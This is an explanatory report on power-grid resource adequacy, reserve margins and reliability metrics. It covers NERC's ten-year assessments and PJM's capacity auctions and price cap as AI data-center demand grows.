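# Grid resource adequacy and reserve margins under AI data-center load growth

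## What resource adequacy means and how a reserve margin is calculated

Resource adequacy is the ability of a power system to meet demand at nearly all hours, despite plant outages and weather that sometimes pushes demand well above the forecast. Planners secure it by arranging for more supply than they expect to use. They usually measure this surplus by the reserve margin, which is capacity in excess of forecast peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. Both are utility engineering terms that now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence because data centers are driving up demand forecasts in North America. Two organizations publish many of the relevant numbers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continental United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market in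 all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to the Chicago area, and in Washington, D.C.

A grid needs spare capacity because supply must match demand from moment to moment, and stored electricity can cover a shortfall only on a small scale and for a few hours. Problems also tend to coincide. In the southeastern United States in 2007, heat drove demand more than 6% above the expected peak while drought cut the output of hydroelectric dams (Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, 2011, *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*).

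Adequacy is only one part of reliability. A grid with plenty of plants can still black out if a line trips and the disturbance spreads within seconds, a danger engineers treat separately as operating security. More generation also doesn't help when a tree falls on a street's wires. Low-voltage distribution systems account for 80% of all supply interruptions to customers, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). Adequacy concerns the hours when supply is tightest relative to demand, so a system that can generate twice what its customers use in a year may still be inadequate if it runs short at seven on a January morning.

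### Counting shortfalls

The reserve margin is simple arithmetic:

reserve margin = (capacity − forecast peak demand) ÷ forecast peak demand

With 120 gigawatts of plants and a forecast peak of 100, the margin is 20%. The forecast is normally a midpoint. NERC's peak forecasts assume average peak weather, and there is an even chance that actual demand will be higher, so a harsh winter can use up part of the margin before any plant fails.

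How often customers would lose power depends on how many plants there are, how large and dependable they are, and whether they tend to fail together, so planners use simulations rather than relying on the reserve margin alone. PJM (2025) started from 31 years of weather and shifted each year by up to six days earlier or later, which gave 403 versions of a future year's hourly demand. It ran each version against 100 scenarios of plant performance built from records since 2012, for a total of 40,300 simulated years. In any hour when the plants cannot meet demand, the model first cuts the use of customers who have agreed to this, then draws on storage, and records any demand still unmet as a shortfall.

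Three averages come out of such a simulation:

- Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days a year with a shortfall in at least one hour.
- Loss-of-load hours (LOLH) is the expected number of hours a year with a shortfall.
- Expected unserved energy (EUE) is the energy that customers would have used in those hours and did not get, in megawatt-hours a year. Planners often divide it by total demand, in parts per million, to compare systems of different sizes.

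Loss of load expectation (LOLE) counts the days with a shortfall, so a 10 MW shortfall lasting an hour and a 10,000 MW shortfall lasting all day each count as one day. Loss of load hours (LOLH) accounts for duration but not for how many megawatts are missing. Expected unserved energy (EUE) accounts for both, but because it is an average, it cannot distinguish many small shortfalls from one rare, severe one. This matters if, as *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024) argues, damage grows faster than the size and length of an outage.

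LOLE can stay constant while shortfalls become longer and deeper, as PJM's latest figures show. PJM calibrates its model to the official standard, a LOLE of 0.1 days a year. Between PJM's study for the year beginning June 2028 and its study for the following year, LOLH rose from 0.348 to 0.377 hours and EUE rose from 1,793.5 to 2,183.7 megawatt-hours, according to *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR), and Effective Load Carrying* (Rocha-Garrido, 2026). Dividing EUE by LOLH gives the average depth of a shortfall, which grew from about 5,200 to 5,800 MW.

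### Where one day in ten years comes from

The common North American standard is an LOLE of 0.1 days a year, better known as "one day in ten years". Billinton and Chu trace its history in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods in the Evaluation*. Interest in probability methods began around 1933, and the founding papers came out of a 1947 conference in Chicago. One of them, *Generating Reserve Capacity Determined by the Probability Method* (1947), by Calabrese, an engineer at New York's Consolidated Edison, set out the basic calculation but named no acceptable level of risk. C. W. Watchorn, who co-wrote another of the 1947 papers, gave an acceptable range that year of one day in 27 years to one in 88, and apparently considered one in 8.66 too risky. By 1950 Watchorn considered one day in eight to ten years reasonable, introducing the figure with the words "It is believed".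 That same year, Calabrese preferred one day in 50 years, counted after the operator had lowered voltage to save power. From 1960 on nearly everyone used one in ten, and Billinton and Chu found no justification for the choice in Watchorn's papers.

Carden and colleagues also surveyed the literature, and the only defense they found for the one-day-in-ten-years standard was that customers were used to roughly that level of service. Planners disagree about what the standard means. Most read it as one event in ten years, but some read it as 24 hours of shortfall in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. On a simulated 40,000 MW system, the one-event reading required a 14.5% reserve margin and the 24-hour reading required 10%. The average customer would lose power for about one minute a year under the one-event reading and seven minutes under the 24-hour reading, compared with about 150 minutes a year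 from faults on local wires.

Carden and colleagues conclude that a reserve target based only on the one-in-ten standard can be too low as well as too high, because spare capacity also protects customers from the extreme prices of a near-shortage. Billinton and Chu describe an Ontario Hydro study that compared expansion plans with reserves from 18% to 38%, counting the cost of outages to customers. Total cost changed little across a range of reliability levels, and slightly too much reserve cost considerably less than too little. Erring on the high side may therefore be fairly cheap, at least at the capacity prices Ontario assumed. The one-in-ten standard is an arbitrary convention, so estimating the cost of missing it requires a separate calculation.

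### A five-plant system

A simple hypothetical system shows how a new data center affects these measures. The system has five 100 MW plants, each with an independent 10% chance of being out of service on any given day. Demand peaks at 300 MW on ten days a year and at 100 MW on the other 355.

On a peak day, the system runs short if three or more plants are out. The probability that three particular plants fail while the other two run is 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081, and there are ten ways to pick the three, so the probability of exactly three failures is 0.0081. Four failures add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of 0.00856. Over ten peak days, that comes to 0.0856 expected shortfall days. On an ordinary day, only the loss of all five plants causes a shortfall. The probability of that is 0.00001, which adds 0.0036 expected shortfall days over the 355 ordinary days. LOLE is therefore about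 0.09 days a year, just within the standard.

Now a data center arrives that draws 100 MW around the clock. Every daily peak rises by 100 MW.

| System | Reserve margin | Chance of shortfall, peak day | Chance of shortfall, ordinary day | LOLE (days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five plants | 67% | 0.86% | 0.001% | 0.09 |
| Five plants and data center | 25% | 8.15% | 0.046% | 0.98 |
| Six plants and data center | 50% | 1.59% | 0.0055% | 0.18 |
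| Seven plants and data center | 75% | 0.27% | 0.0006% | 0.03 |

Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) rises elevenfold, although the plants can produce more than enough energy over the year. Even if each day's peak lasted all day, demand would average about 205 MW, while the plants can average 450 MW.

Adding a sixth 100 MW plant to serve the 100 MW customer restores the old cushion of 200 MW on peak days but leaves LOLE at 0.18, double its original value, because the new plant can fail too. Three failures still cause a shortfall on a peak day, and there are 20 ways to pick three plants out of six, compared with ten ways to pick three out of five. Meeting the standard takes a seventh plant, which leaves some room to spare because plants come in whole units. The effect is much smaller in large systems, where one plant is a tiny share of the fleet, but it doesn't disappear. With PJM's current target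 margin of 20.4%, a customer who adds 100 MW to the peak adds about 120 MW to the capacity PJM needs.

Before the data center was added, the 355 ordinary days added little to LOLE. With it, the risk on each of those days is 46 times as high, and together they contribute 0.16 days to LOLE, which alone exceeds the standard. Even if the data center shut down completely on all ten peak days, LOLE would still be about 0.25. An air-conditioning load of the same size, running only on peak days, would not change the risk on the other 355 days.

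In real systems, plants are scheduled for maintenance in mild months because demand is low then, and steady load reduces that spare capacity. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (September 2026) shows something similar. It projects that autumn shortfalls will be negligible until the year beginning June 2032 and then grow, partly because plants are out for maintenance while October's extreme loads rise. PJM also attributes the growth to the changing mix of plants, so data centers are at most part of the explanation.

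### From installed to unforced capacity

The toy example's least realistic assumption is that plants fail independently. A cold snap can freeze equipment and cut gas supply at many plants on the same morning, and every solar farm stops producing after sunset. As a result, a megawatt of one technology contributes less to reliability than a megawatt of another, so a reserve margin based on total rated output is misleading.

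A resource's installed capacity (ICAP) is its rated output. Its unforced capacity (UCAP) is that output reduced to reflect how much the resource is expected to deliver when the system is most at risk of a shortage. Calculating this reduction is called accreditation. PJM used to reduce a conventional plant's capacity by the plant's own average breakdown rate, so a 100 MW plant with a 10% rate counted as 90 MW. Since the 2025/26 delivery year, which runs from June to May, PJM has used effective load-carrying capability (ELCC), which measures how each type of resource affects shortages.

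PJM first adjusts its model until LOLE is exactly 0.1. It then adds 100 MW of an imaginary plant that never fails, records how much EUE falls, and repeats the test with 100 MW of each real plant type. A type's rating is its EUE reduction as a percentage of the perfect plant's. In the 2027/28 study, the perfect plant cut EUE by 40.6 megawatt-hours, nuclear by 38.6, and solar panels that track the sun by 3.3, which gave nuclear and tracking solar ratings of 95% and 8%. An individual plant's UCAP is its capacity times the rating for its type, adjusted for its own record.

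For 2029/30 the ratings are 96% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 75% for combined-cycle gas, 59% for simple gas turbines without a backup fuel, 57% for four-hour batteries, 37% for onshore wind and 7% for tracking solar.

Solar's rating is low because PJM expects most shortfalls in winter, during the cold hours before sunrise and after dark when panels produce nothing. Rocha-Garrido puts 89% of shortfall hours and 96% of unserved energy in winter. Solar's rating falls as winter's share of shortfall hours rises. It was 8% when that share was 87%, 10% when it was 77%, and is now 7%. Summer shortfalls are also shifting to after 6 p.m., when solar helps less. PJM's *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR), and Effective Load Carrying* (2026), the February predecessor to Rocha-Garrido's presentation, attributes this shift to the retirement of coal and gas units that performed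 well into summer evenings and their replacement by solar farms that perform well only in the afternoon. Batteries are limited by how long shortfalls last. A winter emergency can last more than a day, and there may be no surplus power overnight to recharge a battery that empties on the first evening.

Data centers themselves push risk toward winter. Bressler, a PJM official, told Power Magazine that their round-the-clock draw is "bringing the winter peak closer to the summer peak". Their number is also growing so fast that there are more of them in January than the previous July.

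The winter figures may be unreliable because PJM matches simulated days to past days with similar weather, and the coldest group in the 2025 study contained only seven days of plant performance data since 2012. Poor performance on a few mornings can therefore greatly reduce the value assigned to an entire class of power plants.

PJM's target reserve margin comes from the same simulation. PJM holds the fleet constant and finds the peak load the fleet can serve at an LOLE of 0.1. For 2029/30, a fleet of 203,004 MW ICAP can serve a peak of 166,521 MW, so capacity exceeds the peak by 21.9%. PJM subtracts 1.5 percentage points for the help it assumes from neighboring grids, which leaves 20.4%. It then converts the target into UCAP by multiplying by the fleet's average accreditation, 0.7668. Since 1.204 × 0.7668 = 0.9232, PJM needs UCAP equal to 92.3% of the forecast peak. The requirement can be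 below the peak because UCAP reflects how much one more megawatt contributes in the worst hours, mostly in winter, and the fleet as a whole delivers more than its UCAP on a hot afternoon.

A customer who adds 100 MW to the peak requires 92.3 MW of UCAP. At current ratings, that is about 96 MW of nuclear capacity, 123 MW of combined-cycle gas or 1,300 MW of tracking solar.

The target can rise with no change in the standard because it counts installed megawatts. Every solar farm adds its full ICAP to the numerator but only a little to the load the fleet can serve. PJM attributed 1.2 points of increase between 2026/27 and 2027/28 to a new resource mix that was mainly additional solar. A change in the rules for customers who cut their use on request offset 0.5 points. The latest rise, from 20.0% to 20.4%, came from more extreme winter loads. In October 2025, PJM used an outside vendor's guess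 at which plants will open and close to project that the target would reach 32.7% by 2035/36. Part of that increase comes from counting in ICAP, and PJM warns that a higher target does not necessarily mean a tighter system if total UCAP grows in step. But in the same projection, UCAP grows by about 7% over the nine years to 2035/36, while peak demand grows by 32%.

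## How NERC assesses the next ten years, and what it found

PJM's projection covers one region, but NERC makes a similar projection for the whole continent each year. Its Long-Term Reliability Assessment covers the next ten years in 23 areas. In the latest edition, from January 2026, NERC rates 13 of the 23 areas at elevated or high risk of a supply shortfall by 2030. It attributes most of the growth in demand to new data centers. NERC had not published the next edition by early December 2026.

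NERC is a nonprofit, but US law requires it to make these assessments, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it. NERC can penalize a utility for breaking its operating rules, but it cannot order anyone to build a power plant. Its adequacy ratings are therefore warnings to the regulators, utilities and market operators who can act.

### From utility forecasts to a risk rating

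NERC adds up demand forecasts from utilities and grid operators rather than making its own, and the January 2026 edition mostly uses figures from July 2025. NERC says these include only data centers that have moved past the speculative stage and made the commitments that lead to grid studies. Some planners also discount the demand from the remaining projects. Texas forecasters cut new data centers' demand to a little over half of what developers requested, because existing sites drew much less power when they started up than they had requested.

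NERC sorts planned power plants by how likely they are to open. Tier 1 projects are generally under construction or have signed agreements to connect to the grid, while Tier 2 projects are at an earlier stage, such as a connection study. NERC's main measure, the "anticipated" reserve margin, includes existing plants and Tier 1 projects, minus confirmed retirements. It excludes Tier 2 projects and does not account for the possible loss of another 65 GW of fossil-fueled plants, by rated output, whose owners have announced closures but not begun the formal process.

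These rules make supply look tighter in later years. A data center due in 2030 can already be in a utility's forecast, but a battery that could open the same year doesn't count until it reaches Tier 1. After retirements, Tier 1 projects add only about 60 GW over ten years. NERC calculates that another 190 GW, equal to 70% of Tier 2, would have to open to meet expected demand growth.

Still, even the Tier 1 projections have been too optimistic. The previous edition projected 1,104 GW of capacity at peak in 2025, but the actual figure was 1,070 GW. Solar supplied 75 GW instead of the expected 101 GW, although its rated capacity was only 5 GW below the projection. This suggests that nearly all the expected solar farms were built, but planners had lowered their estimates of how much solar farms produce at peak.

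Regional modelers also simulate every hour of 2027 and 2029. NERC rates an area as high risk if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Loss-of-load hours (LOLH) exceed 2.4 a year.
- Expected unserved energy (EUE) exceeds 20 parts per million of annual demand.
- The area misses its official adequacy target.

An area is at elevated risk if it avoids all three but has an LOLH of at least 0.1 or EUE of at least 2 parts per million, or if plausible extreme conditions could leave it short of power.

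The 2.4-hour limit matches the looser reading of "one day in ten years", which is 24 hours of shortfall per decade. The 20 parts per million limit matches Australia's standard, which accounts for what outages cost customers. NERC knows of no North American planning standard based on unserved energy. Olson, a NERC official, told Power Magazine that the high-risk criteria "generally align with a one-day-in-10-year threshold", but that is true only under the looser reading. PJM's model, calibrated to one shortfall day in ten years, gives an LOLH of 0.377 hours a year. A system that exactly meets PJM's standard would therefore rate as elevated, and its shortfall hours would have to rise more than sixfold to make it high risk on that measure alone.

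The regional models also differ. The western modelers reported 310 shortfall hours in 2029 for the Great Basin, which is mostly in Nevada, Utah and Idaho, even though the area's reserve margin stays above target. Unlike the figures from other regions, theirs are not probability-weighted averages. NERC describes the area as high risk in one place and elevated risk in another.

### What NERC found in January 2026

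NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, a 24% increase on the 2025 peak, according to Utility Dive. Its previous ten-year assessment forecast growth of 132 GW. NERC expects winter peak demand to grow by 245 GW. Both growth rates are the highest since NERC began tracking them in 1995.

NERC's *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) maps each area's worst rating in the five years to 2030, so the map looks worse than most areas' immediate prospects. Three of the high-risk areas are large power markets: PJM; the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the central United States; and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid.

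| Measure | PJM | MISO | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year at high risk | 2029 | 2028 | 2029 |
| LOLH in 2027 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| LOLH in 2029 | 9.97 | 6.61 | 3.64 |
| EUE in 2029 (parts per million) | 65.5 | 42.4 | 18.8 |
| Average depth of shortfall in 2029 (EUE ÷ LOLH) | 6,800 MW | 4,800 MW | 4,700 MW |
| Summer reserve margin in 2029 | 18.9% | 8.6% | 30.8% |
| Target reserve margin in 2029 | 23.9% | 8.5% | 13.8% |

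PJM meets all three high-risk conditions in 2029. Its reserve margin is five percentage points below target, a gap of roughly 8 to 10 GW. Its shortfall hours increase sixteenfold in two years while its reserve margin falls by nine points. Shortfall hours rise steeply in the same way in the five-plant example.

In simulations of 2029, PJM is short of power for an average of about ten hours, by about 6,800 MW at a time. That is 3% to 5% of its winter peak, depending on how much demand has grown by then. Operators would normally handle a gap that size by cutting power to some neighborhoods in turn. Spread over all customers, the missing energy equals about 34 minutes of average use a year, far less than customers already lose to faults on local wires. But the shortfalls would come mainly in winter, when a power cut can leave homes without heat.

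A high-risk rating is not a forecast of a blackout, and NERC says its projections "are not predictions of what will happen". The ten hours are an average over many simulated years, and harsh winters probably account for most of them. The simulation also uses the plants and demand that planners expected in mid-2025, and the warning is meant to change those plans.

### How counting rules change the results

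MISO's rating depends heavily on which plants NERC counts. MISO's reserve margin is just above target in summer 2029, but NERC projects a 7 GW winter shortfall in planned reserves from 2028. The 2029 simulation assumes 14 GW of retirements, nearly three times the average size of the simulated shortfalls, and those retirements may not happen by then. It also omits the plants in a fast-track connection program that FERC approved in July 2025. MISO expects that program to provide 8.6 GW of winter capacity by 2028–29, which NERC says would eliminate the reserve shortfall if the plants open as planned. By mid-2026, MISO's forecast generation additions were outpacing its demand growth, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

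In Texas, the reserve margin depends on how NERC counts data centers. Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, lets ERCOT order new large loads to cut their use before and during grid emergencies. NERC treats the load that can be cut as demand response and subtracts it from peak demand before calculating the margin. A new 1,000 MW data center that ERCOT can fully switch off therefore leaves the margin unchanged. For summer 2026, NERC counts 13.3 GW of Texas demand response, up from 2.7 GW in the previous edition, and it projects 53.1 GW by 2030. ERCOT forecasts that 45 GW of large loads will connect by then, so NERC appears to treat nearly all of them as interruptible.

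Without this change, Texas would have narrowly missed its 13.75% reserve margin target for 2026. ERCOT forecasts a summer peak of 94.65 GW. Subtracting 13.3 GW of demand response leaves 81.35 GW, so NERC's 28.2% reserve margin implies about 104.3 GW of capacity. With only 2.7 GW of demand response, the same capacity would give a margin of 13.4%. ERCOT also began giving wind and solar less credit, which offset most of the gain in the reported margin.

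ERCOT's simulation includes the same curtailments and still gives an LOLH of 3.64 in 2029. The reserve margin describes only the summer peak in average weather, while most of the risk in Texas is in winter, when demand swings widely with temperature. In summer, the riskiest hour is around 9 p.m., after solar output has faded. ERCOT is rated high risk only because of its LOLH, since its unserved energy is just under the 20 parts per million limit and its margin is more than double the target. LOLH excludes any hour in which ERCOT cuts off data centers but supplies everyone else, so a Texas data center could lose grid power for many more hours than the LOLH figure.

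NERC gives PJM a 28.3% reserve margin for 2027, but PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 secured only 14.9%. The target is about 20% in both cases, so most of the gap comes from differences in what counts as capacity. NERC counts existing plants and Tier 1 projects whether or not their owners sold commitments in the auction. It also credits plants with their expected output at the summer peak, which favors solar. Of the solar capacity added across the continent in the year before summer 2026, 54% counts at the summer peak. PJM focuses on winter in its accreditation for 2027/28 and credits tracking solar with only 8%.

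PJM's 28.3% reserve margin appears to overstate its reliability. A margin eight points above target should let PJM easily meet the one-in-ten standard, but its simulated LOLH for 2027 is 0.61, well above the level for a system that only just meets it.

### Calmer outlooks for 2026

NERC's seasonal assessments, which look only a few months ahead, were more reassuring in 2026. The *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) found enough supply for normal peak conditions in every area. It put three areas at elevated risk: New England, Saskatchewan and the US Northwest. Foley & Lardner's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card But Read the Fine Print* (2026) counts six such areas in 2025. MISO, ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool, which serves the Great Plains, all moved from elevated to normal risk. *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages*, a document on the US Senate energy committee's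 website, credits new solar farms and batteries.

NERC also gives them part of the credit. The continent had gained 58 GW of new resources since the previous summer, while forecast peak demand had risen by 11 GW. The comparison overstates the improvement because the 58 GW appears to be rated output. That total includes 30.5 GW of solar, of which NERC expects 16.4 GW to be available at peak.

Several areas had also lowered their demand forecasts since mid-2025 because large loads were connecting more slowly than planned. In Texas, forecast peak demand, net of demand response, fell 4.5%. NERC attributes this to new modeling of customer behavior at peak times and to more demand response from large computing sites, so part of the improvement depends on data centers actually cutting their use.

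The winter assessment, released on November 18, 2026, rated no area high risk. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Quebec, the Canadian Maritimes and parts of the US Southeast were at elevated risk. Demand was expected to rise in 21 of the 23 areas. As a last resort, grid operators in areas with large loads can ask the US Department of Energy for emergency authority to move data centers onto their backup generators. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that pipeline and transmission limits could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England during extreme weather.

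PJM (2026) expects 182,426 MW of operational capacity this winter and a record winter peak of about 147,500 MW. That is a surplus of 24%, or 21% if its expected 3,200 MW of exports count as demand.

These outlooks provide little information about 2029. The January assessment already rated MISO as normal for 2026 and projected that PJM would not reach high risk for another three years. Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* that analysts see the quiet summer as a reprieve and expect data center demand to return by 2030. The delays do show that forecasts for the next year or two can be too high, and forecasts for later years could be too.

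### The Grid Strategies critique

Grid Strategies, a power-sector consulting firm, argues that NERC counts too little supply. In *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, Brooks (2026) added likely projects from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's data on plants waiting to connect, as well as non-firm imports, which neighboring grids may send but have not promised. With both included, New England and the Northwest had enough supply even for once-in-a-decade conditions, so neither would have been at elevated risk.

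The argument about imports is convincing for New England in summer. NERC counted only 409 MW of firm imports there, although a line that opened in January 2026 can bring in up to 1,200 MW from Quebec. Quebec's own demand peaks in winter, so it is likely to have power to spare in July. The argument is weaker in winter, because the same cold snap can strain both grids and Quebec is at elevated risk this winter.

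Counting more unfinished projects is harder to justify because even NERC's more cautious projections have been too high. But NERC's rules can also leave out enough likely supply to change a rating, as with MISO's fast-track plants.

Demand totals may also be too high. A developer may ask several utilities to serve the same data center, so the sum of their forecasts could count it more than once. NERC's requirement that projects have made development commitments should remove many duplicates, though perhaps not all. NERC acknowledges that lower demand forecasts would shrink its projected shortfalls. It also notes that in new PJM and ERCOT forecasts, some near-term projects have slowed or failed to appear, while requests for later years keep growing.

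Grid Strategies and NERC agree that reserve margins are tightening but disagree, mostly about how much new supply will arrive in time. In *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply*, which covers the long-term assessment, Grid Strategies attributes the tighter margins mainly to data centers, other large loads and electrification. It adds that many new sources of supply are in development and that permitting and construction delays add to the risk. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, told Congress in March that the main challenge was the pace of change, and that resources and technical ability were not in question.

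More imports and faster construction would help PJM less than they would help New England or MISO. NERC puts PJM's maximum imports at less than 2% of its own generating capacity. Since the mid-2025 data submission, PJM has added 3.4 GW of winter capacity to its Tier 1 projections and 4.1 GW to the less certain Tier 2, but some of that capacity is due after 2029. Even if all 7.5 GW arrived by then, it would barely exceed the average simulated shortfall of 6.8 GW, and shortfalls in the worst hours would be larger.

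## How PJM's capacity auction works and why it has fallen short

PJM owns no power plants and cannot order anyone to build one. It relies mainly on its capacity auction, in which it pays plant owners to commit to being available in a future delivery year. In each of its last two auctions, for 2027/28 and 2028/29, PJM bought a little over 4% less capacity than it required.

### From a load forecast to a price

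PJM normally holds the main round, the Base Residual Auction, three years before the delivery year, then runs smaller rounds to adjust for changes in demand or supply. Recent main rounds have come later. PJM held the one for 2028/29 in July 2026, about 23 months ahead.

Each auction starts from a forecast of peak load, which PJM multiplies by a factor to find how much unforced capacity (UCAP) it needs. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a factor of 0.9401 and a requirement of 156,013 MW, which implies a forecast peak of about 165,950 MW. The factor includes a 20% target reserve margin but is below 1 because UCAP counts only the accredited share of each resource's capacity, which averages about 0.7834 across the fleet (1.20 × 0.7834 = 0.9401). The target was also 20% for 2027/28, but the factor was 0.926 because average accreditation was lower.

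PJM then sets a demand curve on customers' behalf, since most of them pay retail rates that give them no reason to use less power in a shortage. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, PJM will pay a top price for any quantity up to 99% of the requirement, half that price at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. The top price is normally 1.15 times the cost of a new plant, minus three-quarters of what the plant would earn by selling energy and related services.

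Plant owners submit offers, as do customers willing to cut their use on request. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets the demand curve, and every accepted seller in an area gets the same price. PJM can limit the offer prices of existing plants to stop large sellers from pushing up the price. It did so in July 2026, after the market failed a test for competition.

Since the 2026/27 auction, a price cap and floor have overridden the demand curve. For 2028/29, the cap was $325 per megawatt-day of UCAP and the floor was $175. At the cap, a plant earns about $119,000 a year for each megawatt of UCAP.

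PJM bought 138,318 MW in the July auction, and utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction committed another 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW was 6,831 MW below the requirement. Dividing the total by 0.7834 gives about 190,400 MW of rated output, which is 14.7% above the forecast peak. PJM says such a shortage does not necessarily mean it will fail to meet demand in 2028/29, but it would have to operate with smaller reserves and more risk.

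| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | PJM's simulated price without the cap | Reserve margin | Target | Auction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
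| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

The price rose ninefold in 2025/26, even though PJM was still buying more capacity than its target. Such jumps are possible because demand curves like PJM's are steep. On the current curve, the price falls from its maximum to zero as supply rises from 99% to 106% of the requirement, so losing a modest surplus raises the price sharply. Below 99%, the price stays at the maximum. PJM bought less than 96% of the requirement for 2028/29, so the simulated $554.72 is the maximum price, which PJM calculated in advance. It does not measure the price a developer would have needed to build another plant.

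### Why supply fell short

Demand forecasts have grown much faster than supply. PJM raised its peak forecast by more than 5,400 MW for the 2026/27 auction, which attracted nearly 2,700 MW of new plants and upgrades. For 2027/28 the forecast rose by 5,250 MW, of which data centers accounted for 5,100 MW, according to Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025). At that year's factor, those data centers required about 4,700 MW of UCAP, equal to nearly three-quarters of the 6,516 MW shortfall, while new plants and upgrades supplied 774 MW.

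In the latest round, the forecast peak rose by only 1,375 MW, again largely because of large loads, and the shortfall grew by about 300 MW. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW, but about 2,300 MW of that came from higher average accreditation, which also increased measured supply. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW.

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the 2028/29 auction. He put their share of the cost of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%. The monitor's earlier estimates compared each auction's actual cost with the cost without existing or expected data centers. The price cap reduces the actual cost and therefore this difference, so the data centers' share would probably be larger without the cap.

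Earlier retirements had left PJM little room for this growth. Owners closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). New gas plants replaced many of the old coal units, and reserves stayed comfortable while demand was flat, but the region used up its surplus. Closures are continuing, and in the 2028/29 auction coal offers fell by 3,541 MW of UCAP, mainly because of planned retirements. Gas offers rose by 5,550 MW, but much of the increase came from better accreditation and from plants that had changed fuel or skipped an earlier auction.

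Stricter accreditation contributed less to the shortfall than the rise in the reserve target did. When PJM changed its accreditation method for 2025/26, the average generator's credit fell from about 96% of its rated output to 79%. Generators offered 18.6 GW more rated capacity than the year before, partly because Dominion's territory in Virginia had joined the auction, but the UCAP they offered fell by 9.2 GW. That drop overstates the effect on the shortfall, because a uniform cut in accreditation would lower the requirement by the same proportion and leave the reserve margin unchanged. If the target had stayed at 17.7%, the 2028/29 auction would have missed it by 3.0 percentage points instead of 5.3.

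The target and the accreditation ratings both depend on how plants will perform in extreme cold, which is disputed. Lahvis and colleagues report that the market monitor considers plant failures in the 2014 and 2022 winter storms unrepresentative, because PJM now starts plants earlier when it expects severe weather. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that this has solved the problem. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that built its own version of the model and shares the method only with subscribers.

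New plants also take a long time to connect. To open by June 2027, a project probably had to apply to PJM between 2015 and 2021, so developers decided to apply before prices rose. PJM says it has since sped up its reviews and that the main obstacles are now local permits and equipment shortages. PJM has an interest in that conclusion because it runs the reviews, but there is evidence for it. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have signed or received connection agreements, yet many are still stalled. Since 2020, developers have canceled 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas.

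### The dispute over the price cap

The cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. It was originally meant to cover two auctions, but Power Magazine reports that it now covers four, through 2029/30. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two, according to Utility Dive. Using a simulation, PJM estimated another $13.3 billion in savings for 2028/29.

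PJM warns that a price cap set below its demand curve can reduce investment and therefore supply. But in the July auction, the cap had little effect on supply because almost all the capacity that could be sold was already in the auction. In the simulation without the cap, PJM bought only 77 MW more, about 1% of the shortfall, and customers paid $13.3 billion more.

The simulation used the offers that owners made under the cap, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without it. The simulation also cannot show whether higher prices would have led developers to start plants that might open in 2030 or later. But the cap is only one obstacle for developers. The auction guarantees a price for one year, while a plant needs decades of income. Lahvis and colleagues add that developers cannot be sure how many data centers will arrive or what rules PJM will adopt next, and conclude that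 one-year prices are not enough to attract new plants.

Repeated rule changes may add to this uncertainty. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Howland (2026) reports that Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop". The cap has clearly saved customers money so far. It could plausibly also reduce future supply, but that effect has not been measured.

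### A one-time purchase to fill the gap

PJM's rules call for a special backstop auction if three main auctions in a row end more than one percentage point below the target. Two have done so, and PJM's board decided not to wait for a third. On July 27, 2026, the board told PJM to file with FERC a plan for a backstop purchase and a separate proposal for managing large loads during shortages, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026).

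The plan is to buy the roughly 6,800 MW missing from the 2028/29 auction under commitments of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. That limit almost equals the simulated price without the auction's price cap. PJM would subtract from the 6,800 MW any qualifying capacity that large loads secure through private contracts.

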